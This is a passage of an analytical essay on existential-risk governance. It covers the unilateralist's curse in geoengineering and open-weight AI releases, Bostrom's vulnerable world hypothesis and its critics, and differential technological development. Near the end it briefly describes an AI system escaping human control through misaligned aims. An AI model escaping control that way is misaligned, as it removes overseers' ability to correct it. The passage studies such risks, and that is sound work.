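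Laboratory experiments have supported the free-driver prediction. In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (2020), Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues found that participants produced more geoengineering than was best for the group, which reduced their welfare. Letting them counteract each other's efforts led to heavy losses and very unequal payoffs. In *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues let participants pay one another to hold back. In theory these payments should have solved the problem, but they had only a modest effect, especially in larger groups. Both experiments involve conflicting preferences, so they don't test whether the unilateralist's curse arises among well-meaning people with different information.

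The number of countries that could act alone may also be small. In a 2025 study (summarised in the Salata Institute's *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*), Horton, Smith and Keith considered a programme to cool the planet by 1 °C by mid-century. They concluded that it would need at least a hundred specialised aircraft. Ten states could manage this, but only the United States and China could continue against strong opposition. In the curse model, reducing the number of agents from ten to two lowers the chance of a harmful project from 82 to 29 per cent.

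Geoengineering also gives other countries time to respond, because the country doing it would have to keep spraying to maintain the cooling, whereas a scientist needs to publish a virus's genome only once. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the Earth by about 0.5 °C, but the effect faded within a year or two.

### Open weights

Publishing an AI model's weights is like publishing a genome in that nobody can recall all the copies, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* observes that the decision to publish "rests solely on the judgment of their developers", with no shared standards. The unilateralist's curse models this situation, in which several agents can each take an irreversible step alone.

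More developers can now publish a powerful model. In OpenAI's August 2025 tests, its open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological risk. Leading Chinese open models did about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts GLM 5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, within one percentage point of leading American models.

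Some proposals to restrict the release of AI models would also counter the curse, though the main arguments for them are that release is irreversible and that models could be misused. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it irresponsible to publish models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, and recommends independent evaluation before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on a model's demonstrated safety. Either proposal would reduce the power of the most optimistic developer, but only where the rules apply. Bostrom and colleagues had noted the same weakness in national laws. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules against open models would hand leadership to other countries.

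Supporters of open weights also disagree with their opponents about values. Microsoft (2026) supports open models in an open letter, citing competition and users' control over the technology they rely on. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a commentary on the letter, describes open models as the only AI a user can truly own, but accepts that they make it easier for criminals to use AI. If developers disagree about how much freedom is worth, or stand to profit from release, sharing safety data won't make them agree. The debate then resembles Weitzman's problem, with the developer keenest on openness choosing for everyone.

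The curse model also assumes that a project's value doesn't depend on what others do, which is doubtful for AI. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) reports that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the best closed models. If a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, releasing another adds little benefit or harm. So as the number of capable developers grows, a harmful release becomes more likely, but each later release has less effect.

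*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models who could get a similar capability elsewhere if a developer withheld its own. The baseline assumes that skilled attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and ordinary defenders about 1.43 years. After one year of withholding, 61 per cent of the attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders would have one. Immediate release would have helped more of the defenders by giving everyone the capability, but it would also have helped casual criminals, most of whom would otherwise have had nothing. Commey does not conclude that release is better. Each of the four policies he compares, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, comes out best under some assumptions.

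### Whether any rule rests on the argument

No law or international agreement seems to be based on the unilateralist's curse. Martin and Moore (2025) find "virtually no global governance structures" that specifically regulate geoengineering with stratospheric particles. The Regulatory Review's *It Only Takes One* describes a legal framework they have proposed.

A US rule on AI issued in January 2025 would have worked against the remedy for the unilateralist's curse. It put export controls on the weights of certain closed models but exempted any model whose weights were public, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. A company could therefore have escaped the controls by publishing a model's weights, which nobody can undo. The government rescinded the rule in May 2025.

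Many other rules, including drug approval and the review of dangerous experiments, stop people from acting alone. Lawmakers didn't need the curse to justify these rules, since it is enough to believe that a scientist may be careless or mistaken. Under the model, review is useful even when every scientist is competent and well-meaning, and each should require stronger evidence before going ahead as more laboratories become able to do the work. A rule that became stricter as the number of capable laboratories or companies grew would be good evidence that lawmakers had adopted the idea.

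The argument has had more influence on informal behaviour, mostly among people close to the field. According to *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, they tend to cite it when they want to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues addressed their principle to people about to act, but anyone about to object has the same reason to follow it.

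## The vulnerable world hypothesis and its reception

The unilateralist's curse concerns people who do harm while trying to help. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered a wider range of dangers from new technology, including people who want to destroy civilisation and states with strong incentives to risk destroying it. He concluded that a general defence would require much more surveillance and much stronger global governance.

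Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default" destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People can't put a drawn ball back, so he thinks humanity's strategy is to hope that the urn contains no black ball.

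### The hypothesis and its threshold

Informally, the hypothesis is that there is at least one black ball in the urn. Bostrom's exact version is conditional. If technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is his name for the present world order, which has three features:

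- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
- Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially when their vital security interests are at stake.
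- Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of a world government. Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition" also covers states' lack of full control over individuals. Even well-run states, for example, fail to prevent every murder.

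Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people today and, as a share of humanity, more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. The economic threshold also far exceeds the Great Depression, when world output fell by 15 per cent or less and mostly recovered within a few years.

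The hypothesis is about global catastrophe, from which humanity might recover. Bostrom mentions a stricter version about existential catastrophe but chooses a lower threshold because he wants to know when the danger would justify drastic measures. He reasons that even people who are highly suspicious of government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

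Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation is not necessarily doomed. A new defence could end a period of vulnerability, and stronger institutions could prevent a disaster in the meantime.

### Four types of vulnerability

A Type-1 vulnerability arises when mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can achieve it. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The American government could ban nuclear physics, but some physicists would guess the reason, and spies or careless employees would leak it. After losing a few cities, the government could confiscate glass and batteries, but it would never find them all. In reality, a bomb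 needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce.

A weapon that is harder to make can still create a Type-1 vulnerability if it is more destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a disease that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

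In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. During the Cold War, missile submarines discouraged a first strike because some would survive to retaliate. In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, submarines are instead easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, so each side might attack for fear that the other is about to. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a time when American forces knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were, which makes the scenario more plausible.

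In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each have an incentive to do a little damage, and the total is devastating even without any powerful actor. Bostrom's example, "worse global warming", is a world where carbon emissions cause 15 or 20 °C of warming. He doubts that self-restraint would work. If an action would devastate civilisation once half of humanity took it, he thinks that saving each person less than 1 per cent of their income might tempt that half. If people became more altruistic and the threshold rose to 2 per cent, this would help only when the saving lay between the two figures.

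A Type-0 disaster happens by accident, because a technology carries a hidden risk. Before the first atomic test in 1945, scientists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. Before the Castle Bravo test in 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons. The bomb produced 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. If a nuclear explosion could have ignited the atmosphere, and scientists had missed that danger as they later missed the effect of the lithium, the first test would have ended life on Earth.

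Even that case would not be a pure accident, because the Americans feared that Germany would build a bomb first and might have run the test despite a known risk. In a true Type-0 disaster, people would use the technology even if they could coordinate perfectly, because they would expect it to do more good than harm. Bostrom's clearer example is "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment unexpectedly converts the planet into strange matter. Analysts put the chance of this at practically zero, but their analysis could contain a mistake, as the lithium calculation did.

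Physics experiments might also trigger vacuum decay, in which empty space falls into a more stable state and destroys everything the change reaches. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025) asked experts to assume that space is unstable in this way and to estimate the chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could set off the change. The 20 answers averaged 18.8 per cent, but 11 were zero. The respondents who thought it possible suggested machines such as a particle accelerator as large as the Sun, so no foreseeable technology poses this danger.

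### Why a few people are enough

Type-1 vulnerabilities depend on how many people could cause a disaster as well as how many want to. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people have the means, that each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any year, and that one attempt is enough. If the attempts are independent, the chance that nobody tries in a given year is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of a disaster is about 63 per cent a year.

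| People with the means | Chance of disaster in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 1 million | 63% | Almost 100% |

Everyone in the table is equally unlikely to attack, so the risk rises only because more people are able to. This is why Bostrom worries about technologies that give destructive power to ordinary people.

If each attack could destroy only one city, it would take hundreds of attackers to bring down civilisation. Bostrom also finds it plausible that there would be that many, because he thinks more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment.

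He also argues that halving this group would reduce the risk by much less than half, perhaps by 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people, a billion or everyone, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Halving the group shrinks it by only about a third of an order of magnitude. If the uncertainty spans three orders, the risk falls by about 10 percentage points, and if it spans six, by about 5.

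The arithmetic's weak point is its assumption that anyone who tries will succeed. Real attackers make mistakes, quarrel and get caught. If only one attempt in a hundred worked, the chance of a million capable people causing a disaster would be about 1 per cent a year, which is still roughly 63 per cent over a century.

### Four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world

People could restrict technology, but stopping all invention would be so harmful that Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe in itself. Delaying dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones would give people more time, but it would not protect them from a weapon with no adequate defence.

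Societies could try to change human motives so that fewer people wanted to destroy or exploit. The remaining two measures, preventive policing and global governance, are the ones Bostrom considers most general.

Bostrom illustrates extreme policing with a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to computers. If the software detects suspicious activity, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, which is less than 1 per cent of world output.

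Effective global governance would make it possible to ban all states from using a black-ball technology and to enforce the ban. A world government could do this, but so could a single superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency.

The table summarises Bostrom's view of how well three of these measures would work. It leaves out restricting technology, which he treats mainly as a way to gain time.

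| Vulnerability | Changing motives | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, easy nukes | Little use unless almost nobody still wants destruction | Essential | Needed if some states refuse to police their citizens |
| Type 2a, safe first strike | Could help, since only a few states matter | Might make conflict between states worse | Essential |
| Type 2b, worse global warming | Helps only in a narrow range of cases | Often unnecessary, since states can punish polluters afterwards | Needed to make every state do its part |

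Type-0 disasters, which come from a technology's hidden risks, fit awkwardly into this scheme. According to the hypothesis, devastation is likely unless the world leaves its semi-anarchic condition, but a hidden risk could also destroy a perfectly policed and governed world. Greater caution might help, as long as less cautious people did not then use the same technology. Bostrom claims only that policing and governance together would stabilise "most" vulnerabilities.

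Bostrom doubts that there would be time to wait for a definite threat before accepting such measures, as most people would prefer. A laboratory might publish a result and a blogger might explain a week later how anybody could use it for mass destruction, whereas a surveillance system would take years to build. He suggests that governments could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, but he admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky even if the rest were never switched on.

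### Whether such a technology exists

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson responded to a working-paper version of Bostrom's article. Many people in the technology world were warning that individuals and small groups could do more and more damage with germs, bombs and computers, but Hanson had never seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these. He later added a remark by Sandberg, who had compared weapons by lethality per dollar and found that the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equal, and who had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

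This is good evidence against a steady increase in danger, but Bostrom's hypothesis requires only one dangerous discovery. Hanson also acknowledged that the paper did not claim the world is vulnerable. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and told colleagues, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off.

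Nielsen uses the term "recipes for ruin" for cheap, simple and hugely destructive procedures that are nearly impossible to govern. To show how such a recipe could stay hidden, he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand whose grains have a thin protective coating. Ordinary fires cannot burn there, so the inhabitants have hardly any reason to fear fire. But a little oxygen and an intense spark could ignite the magnesium, which would burn hot enough to release more oxygen from the carbon dioxide, and the fire would spread across the planet. Only people who understood the chemistry would suspect the danger, and the same knowledge would enable them to start the fire.

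Nielsen made only basic checks of the chemistry, and his planet is no evidence that Earth has a similar weakness. But the example does counter the argument that any disaster that was easy to cause would already have happened by chance. Natural processes combine matter more or less at random and have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, whereas people who understand the chemistry can search for the dangerous ones.

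Nielsen doubts that anyone could test the hypothesis in the usual way. An invention that destroyed civilisation would show that a black ball existed, but not that disaster had been almost inevitable, and no number of harmless inventions can rule out a black ball among those still to come. People therefore rely on intuition, which varies with their training. He suggests that physicists and chemists are more likely than economists to expect surprises from nature.

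The hypothesis also assumes that some people want to cause mass destruction. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković accepts that such people exist but objects to treating their number as fixed. He argues that totalitarian rule creates many of them, and names this effect after Ye Wenjie in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade.

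Ćirković is right that governments could try to reduce the number of would-be destroyers, but a novel is not evidence of how many of them totalitarianism produces. Aum Shinrikyo, for instance, arose in democratic Japan. Bostrom's point about halving the group also suggests that the benefit would be limited, although Ćirković replies that even a partial reduction would buy time.

### Whether inventions protect as well as destroy

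Ćirković also objects that the urn makes invention look random. He wants researchers to map possible technologies in advance, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that society can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to car repair, where a good mechanic does not need to know every one of a car's tens of thousands of parts, only which groups of parts do what and which are likely to fail.

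The comparison is optimistic, because mechanics learn from cars that have already broken down. A good map would also be an information hazard, since it would show attackers where to look. But Ćirković is right that people can often foresee some of an invention's dangers. Bostrom partly conceded this by suggesting that the balls might have textures that hint at their colours, and that elastic bands might connect some of them, so that pulling out one brings out others.

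*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, argues for faster progress because one invention can make another less dangerous. A new vaccine, for example, could turn a black ball grey. If every dangerous invention has an "antidote" somewhere in the urn, people should draw as many balls at once as they can, because the antidote may then come with the danger. Drawing faster also shortens the wait for the antidote when the danger comes first.

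The benefit of drawing several balls at once may be small. If an urn of 100 balls contains one black ball and one antidote, and people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes out before the antidote half the time. If they draw ten at a time, there is a 1 in 11 chance that both come out together, so the black ball comes out first about 45 per cent of the time.

In the comments on the essay, one reader raised a more serious problem, which is that discovering an antidote protects no one until people produce and use it. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while defenders may need to maintain protection everywhere. The author replied that "antidote" should mean something cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger as soon as both exist. For example, a virus that cost an attacker $5 per infection might call for vaccines at $1 a dose.

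That definition makes the argument valid but leaves its main assumption unsupported. The essay argues that at most about one ball in 500 million is black, so there are more than enough white balls for each black one to have its own antidote. But a world with millions of useful inventions could still lack a vaccine for one particular disease. Nielsen argues more modestly that the danger of a technology depends on its surroundings, as fire is less deadly in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire service. This is a reason to build defences, but not to assume that a defence against every weapon exists.

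### Surveillance and world government as catastrophic risks

Bostrom acknowledged that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority control private life. He also acknowledged that a world government would be a single point of failure, because a bad regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. But he wrote "almost nothing" about such drawbacks because, he said, people already know them well. Hanson objected that someone who looks for new benefits of governance should also look for new dangers. He worried that extreme scenarios would lead to bad policy, as lawyers think extreme cases lead to bad law, because equally extreme scenarios could favour less governance.

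*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* describes some of those dangers. A world state would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would suppress dissent, look for scapegoats and block any invention that might strengthen its rivals. It might also search for black balls itself, since weapons would help it keep control. The panopticon's software would watch nearly everyone on Earth and could call in armed officers. The essay describes such software as an enormous AI risk in its own right.

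The essay notes that many of the deadliest events in history were massacres or famines that states inflicted on their own people. It includes the caveat that none of these disasters killed 15 per cent of humanity. But no past state ruled the whole world, so past states could not have killed that large a share as easily as a world government could.

Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance leads to totalitarianism, totalitarianism radicalises more people, and governments respond with more surveillance. The earlier arithmetic suggests that this effect would have to be very strong to cancel the benefit of surveillance. If a surveillance system stopped 99 per cent of attempts, the yearly chance of disaster would fall from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the system also doubled the number of attempts, the chance would still be about 2 per cent.

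The same arithmetic shows how demanding Bostrom's remedy is. A 1 per cent chance each year adds up to about 63 per cent over a century. To reduce the risk to 1 per cent per century, the system would have to stop 99.99 per cent of attempts in every country for a hundred years. A system that fell somewhat short of this might take away much of the world's privacy and still fail.

Nielsen asks whether surveillance could be "provably beneficial", with strong guarantees that it would protect liberty while detecting catastrophic threats. He observes that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens, yet technology companies have done less harm than he would have expected. The comparison is limited because Apple cannot imprison him and he can buy another phone. Bostrom had suggested similar safeguards for a surveillance system. Several independent bodies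 would have to approve each use, and the system would reveal only the information a decision requires.

Either design would need to withstand misuse by the people who run it. The reader who pointed out that antidotes take time to deploy also argued that strong surveillance might be needed only temporarily and only for particular activities. Bostrom himself quotes Julian Sanchez's warning that a surveillance system, once established, would be difficult to dismantle.

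A more immediate obstacle to stronger global governance is that states have shown little interest in it. UN members would not give the Secretary-General standing authority even to convene an emergency platform, a far weaker power than the one Bostrom describes. They might agree to more after a disaster, but Bostrom doubts they would do so in time.

People disagree about the remedies partly because they make different assumptions about what would happen without them. If a weapon of mass destruction that was easy to make already existed, even a dangerous world government might be the better choice. If such a weapon has only a 10 per cent chance of ever appearing, a world government with a more than 10 per cent chance of causing equal devastation would do more harm than good, even if it prevented every attack. Nobody has reliable figures for either risk.

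### Whether Bostrom recommends them

Commenters on the essay disagreed about whether Bostrom was proposing a surveillance state or only describing what would follow if the hypothesis were true. One insisted that Bostrom only analyses the positions that the essay treats as his own. The essayist replied by quoting the policy summary at the start of Bostrom's paper, according to which a general defence against some black balls "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance".

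Bostrom says that his analysis provides a *pro tanto* reason for more surveillance and stronger global governance, meaning one that counts in their favour but that other reasons may outweigh. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not judge whether the measures would be good overall. He suggests starting with limited steps, such as background checks in some laboratories, better outbreak monitoring and closer control of DNA synthesis.

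Bostrom does not recommend the panopticon, but his paper is not neutral either. He tells readers that their view of such measures "should therefore become more favourable", and that fundamental changes may be the only way to achieve general protection. He also describes the panopticon in vivid detail but leaves most of the case against it to others. One commenter thought the essay overstated Bostrom's position, but added that Bostrom could have been clearer because many people had come away with the same impression.

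Ćirković defends Bostrom on different grounds, arguing that the measures would increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the threat, and that the political scientists Hobson and Corry (2023) misunderstood this. The defence is too generous, because Bostrom argues that some systems may have to exist before anybody can see a specific threat.

### What readers took from the paper

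The idea circulated online before *Global Policy* published the paper. A forum post, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, shared the working paper's headings, a few definitions and its conclusion, because the poster did not expect to have time to read it all. Hanson published his criticism on 16 November 2018, and the news site Vox quoted it within three days. Bostrom also gave a TED talk on the subject.

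Bostrom and van der Merwe, in *How vulnerable is the world?*, rewrote the argument for readers of the magazine Aeon. They kept the urn, the easy nuclear weapons and the freedom tag, but left out the numerical threshold and the Type-0 accidents. They also dropped "or by default" from the definition of a black ball, leaving a technology that "invariably" destroys its inventors. This makes the image more frightening but less accurate, because policing and governance are meant to change the default. They again said that they were not judging the balance of the arguments.

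Other readers dropped that reservation and stated the conclusion with more certainty than Bostrom had. Xiaohu Zhu, who translated the working paper into Chinese as *弱势世界假设* (Bostrom, 2018), wrote in a foreword that "we need to improve the ability of preventive policing and global governance". The essay on Enlightenment values takes the same conclusion to be Bostrom's plan and argues against it.

Ćirković calls the paper widely cited and names four academic responses. Sears (2020) and Hobson and Corry wrote about "existential security" in *Global Policy*, which had published the hypothesis. Manheim (2020) adapted Bostrom's title in *Futures*, proposing a "fragile world hypothesis" about complexity and systemic risk. Liedo Fernández and Rueda (2021) defended "posthuman vulnerability" in *Scientia et Fides*. The debate has reached security studies, futures research and philosophy. Ćirković's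 assessment is less independent, since he co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom.

Nielsen's notes are the clearest use of this reasoning in writing on AI. He believes that many disputes about the dangers of superintelligence depend on whether people think they live in a vulnerable world or a "friendly" one, where catastrophe is extremely unlikely even without stronger institutions. But he had largely developed his idea of recipes for ruin before he read Bostrom's paper, so the two reached the same idea partly independently. He also loosely describes the hypothesis as a claim that intelligent species wipe themselves out, whereas Bostrom's threshold is a catastrophe at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population.

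Two AI papers from 2025 use similar ideas, but the resemblance doesn't show that they borrowed from Bostrom. *The Loss of Control Playbook* describes a "state of vulnerability" in which an AI system has, or could acquire, enough ability and access to escape human control. The trigger is a malfunction or a mismatch between the system's aims and people's, not a person who wants destruction. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that a rapid burst of new technology would raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years, but adds that technology can also protect people. Bostrom's own AI example is a Type-2a race, in which a company releases an unsafe system to avoid losing its lead to a more reckless rival.

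In biosecurity and government, policies that resemble Bostrom's proposals are also weak evidence that the hypothesis had influence. Bostrom favoured vetting laboratory staff and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. But he notes that the United States already vetted people who handle dangerous pathogens, and Esvelt had proposed near-universal screening of DNA orders in 2018. The definitions in the 2022 American Act and the wording of the UN's Pact can also be understood without the idea of a black ball. A law that cited the hypothesis to justify new surveillance powers would be much stronger evidence.

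Bostrom's urn metaphor has spread more easily than his typology of vulnerabilities. Even critics who think the metaphor misleads, such as Ćirković, argue in terms of black balls. The forum post *Civilizational vulnerabilities* sets out Bostrom's types, and Ćirković uses them to suggest that radicalisation would mainly worsen Types 1 and 2a. But most of the argument about surveillance concerns only Type 1. Readers who know only that argument may miss that Bostrom doubts domestic surveillance would help prevent a nuclear first strike, and that he warns stronger state control may have made past wars bloodier.

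## Differential technological development

The general remedies in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, preventive policing and global governance, would require powers that governments do not have. Bostrom made a less demanding proposal in 2002, in the paper that introduced the concept of existential risk. That proposal, differential technological development, is to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones so that the protection arrives first.

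### The 2002 principle

Bostrom started from the premise that it is probably impossible to stop people from developing a technology that is feasible and could make a lot of money. The world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, so no ban can be fully enforced, at least for technologies that do not need rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but not for nanobots (microscopic robots that could copy themselves in the wild), because a single breach could kill everyone.

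People can still affect how fast each technology develops, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. Bostrom therefore recommended "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

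He called a development neutral if it helped attack and defence equally, but made an exception for progress by countries "we identify as responsible", because it would increase their lead over potential enemies. The exception is awkward because nearly every government considers itself responsible.

Bostrom added in *Superintelligence* (2014) that policymakers can affect when a technology arrives by turning "funding spigots on or off" (quoted on the web page *differential technology development*). His 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" repeated the principle with more emphasis on technologies that raise or lower existential risk.

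Sandberg's book chapter *Differential Technology Development* connects the principle to what Bostrom calls the technology completion conjecture. Under this conjecture, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. The order in which technologies arrive can still matter a great deal. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and he writes that if vaccines had come first, the New World would have escaped its massive pandemics.

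### What a shorter gap is worth

Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in 2030, protection against it arrives in 2045, and the chance of a catastrophe is 2 per cent a year in between. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for all 15 years is 0.98^15, or about 74 per cent, so the total risk is about 26 per cent.

| Change | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Gap | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
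| None | 2030 | 2045 | 15 years | 26% |
| Delay the danger by five years | 2035 | 2045 | 10 years | 18% |
| Bring the protection forward by five years | 2030 | 2040 | 10 years | 18% |
| Do both | 2035 | 2040 | 5 years | 10% |
| Delay everything by five years | 2035 | 2050 | 15 years | 26% |

The principle is "differential" because delaying everything equally only postpones the risk. In this example, doubling the speed of all research from 2030 would shrink the gap to seven and a half years and reduce the total risk to 14 per cent.

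Bostrom used similar reasoning in 2002 to argue that superintelligence should come early. Superintelligence would bring its own dangers, but humanity would have to face those eventually, and it could shorten the wait between the first dangerous nanobots and an adequate defence. The argument depends on the assumption that faster research does not raise the yearly risk. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) points out that superintelligence would make the situation worse if it helped attackers more than defenders.

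The table also assumes that the protection is perfect and everybody has it as soon as it exists. If it removed only 90 per cent of the danger, a risk of 0.2 per cent a year would remain. Even so, cutting the gap from 15 years to 5 would reduce the total risk over the technology's first century from 38 to 25 per cent.

### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Jonas Sandbrink, Sandberg and three colleagues restated the principle for a wider audience in the 2022 preprint *Differential technology development*. They advised delaying technologies that increase risk and favouring three kinds that reduce it. The examples in this table come from Sandberg's chapter, which draws on the same work.

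| Class | Effect | Example from biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Creates a danger or makes one worse | Research that makes a pathogen more transmissible |
| Safety | Modifies the risky technology itself | Weak points that scientists deliberately build into a modified pathogen |
| Defensive | Reduces the danger without changing the risky technology | A universal vaccine against a whole class of pathogens |
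| Substitute | Provides the same benefit with less risk | A non-viral way of vaccinating wild animals, instead of a vaccine that spreads from animal to animal as a virus |

Safety technologies are the most sensitive to timing, because they often work badly when engineers add them late. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with electronic locks to prevent misuse. The armed forces resented the locks and were slow to adopt them. Sandberg notes that officers may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros.

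Solar power, a substitute for fossil fuels, is the best evidence that people can speed up a chosen technology. Its early research was costly and its electricity uncompetitive, but supporters persisted, first because fossil fuels were finite and later because of pollution and climate change. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 per cent with every doubling of the total shipped, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90 per cent. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme also brought their technologies forward, probably by a decade or more, but he considers them poor models because a superpower in an arms race spent a noticeable share of its budget on each.

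In a forum post announcing their preprint on differential technology development, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues wrote that people had discussed the idea widely but "within a limited community". They wanted to reach researchers and policymakers outside it. They had considered calling the idea "responsible innovation sequencing" but kept the established name.

*Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), published in *Science and Public Policy* two years after the earlier version, gives the same advice under a new name, and its abstract no longer mentions catastrophic risk. A policymaker who learns the reasoning from this article may never connect it with existential-risk studies. Because the work began at the Future of Humanity Institute, the article is outreach by the field itself and not yet evidence that outsiders have taken up the idea.

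### Precaution, responsible innovation and economics

Stronger forms of the precautionary principle require people who want to introduce a risky technology to show that it is safe. The principle applies to one technology at a time and can only delay or allow it. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development involves comparing technologies, and it can be a reason to develop some of them faster. He accepted the weak version of the precautionary principle, that a danger counts even when nobody is sure it is real, but thought that rules about the burden of proof easily become too simple.

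*Safe-by-Design in Engineering* describes how a European Union call for research proposals set the precautionary principle against an "innovation principle", which favours an invention's potential benefits over its potential risks. Neither principle offers a way to choose between two promising but risky inventions, or to decide which should be developed first.

Responsible innovation is closer to differential technological development. Inga Ulnicane describes it as an approach, popular in Europe over the past decade, for aligning research with society's interests, needs and values. Sandbrink and his co-authors presented their principle as part of this tradition, but argued that work in the tradition had mostly focused on shaping individual technologies and had neglected how one technology can reduce the risk of another.

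Safe-by-Design, a branch of responsible innovation, resembles the "safety" class in the table because developers using it consider safety from the beginning, but it has a separate history. According to *Business as usual*, the term came from early worries about the unknown risks of nanomaterials, and the approach resembles older engineering traditions such as inherent safety. Engineers who build in safeguards early have therefore not necessarily borrowed anything from Bostrom, even though he also worried about nanotechnology.

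Economists began studying what steers invention much earlier. John Hicks suggested in 1932 that when labour becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to save it. In 2012, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues applied a modern version of this theory to climate change and recommended combining a carbon tax with subsidies for clean research. This combination would slow a harmful technology and speed up its substitute, and they derived it from economics alone. Bostrom's contribution is to draw attention to the period before protection is ready, when a single event could do irreversible harm.

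### Defensive accelerationism

The best-known version of the principle outside existential-risk studies comes from Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain. His essay *My techno-optimism* (November 2023) was partly a response to a manifesto in which the investor Marc Andreessen argued for faster technological progress. Buterin agreed that technology had done enormous good and that even a decade's delay would do great harm. But he thought that the direction of progress mattered too, and that maximising profit would not lead to the right one. He pointed out that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to restore it.

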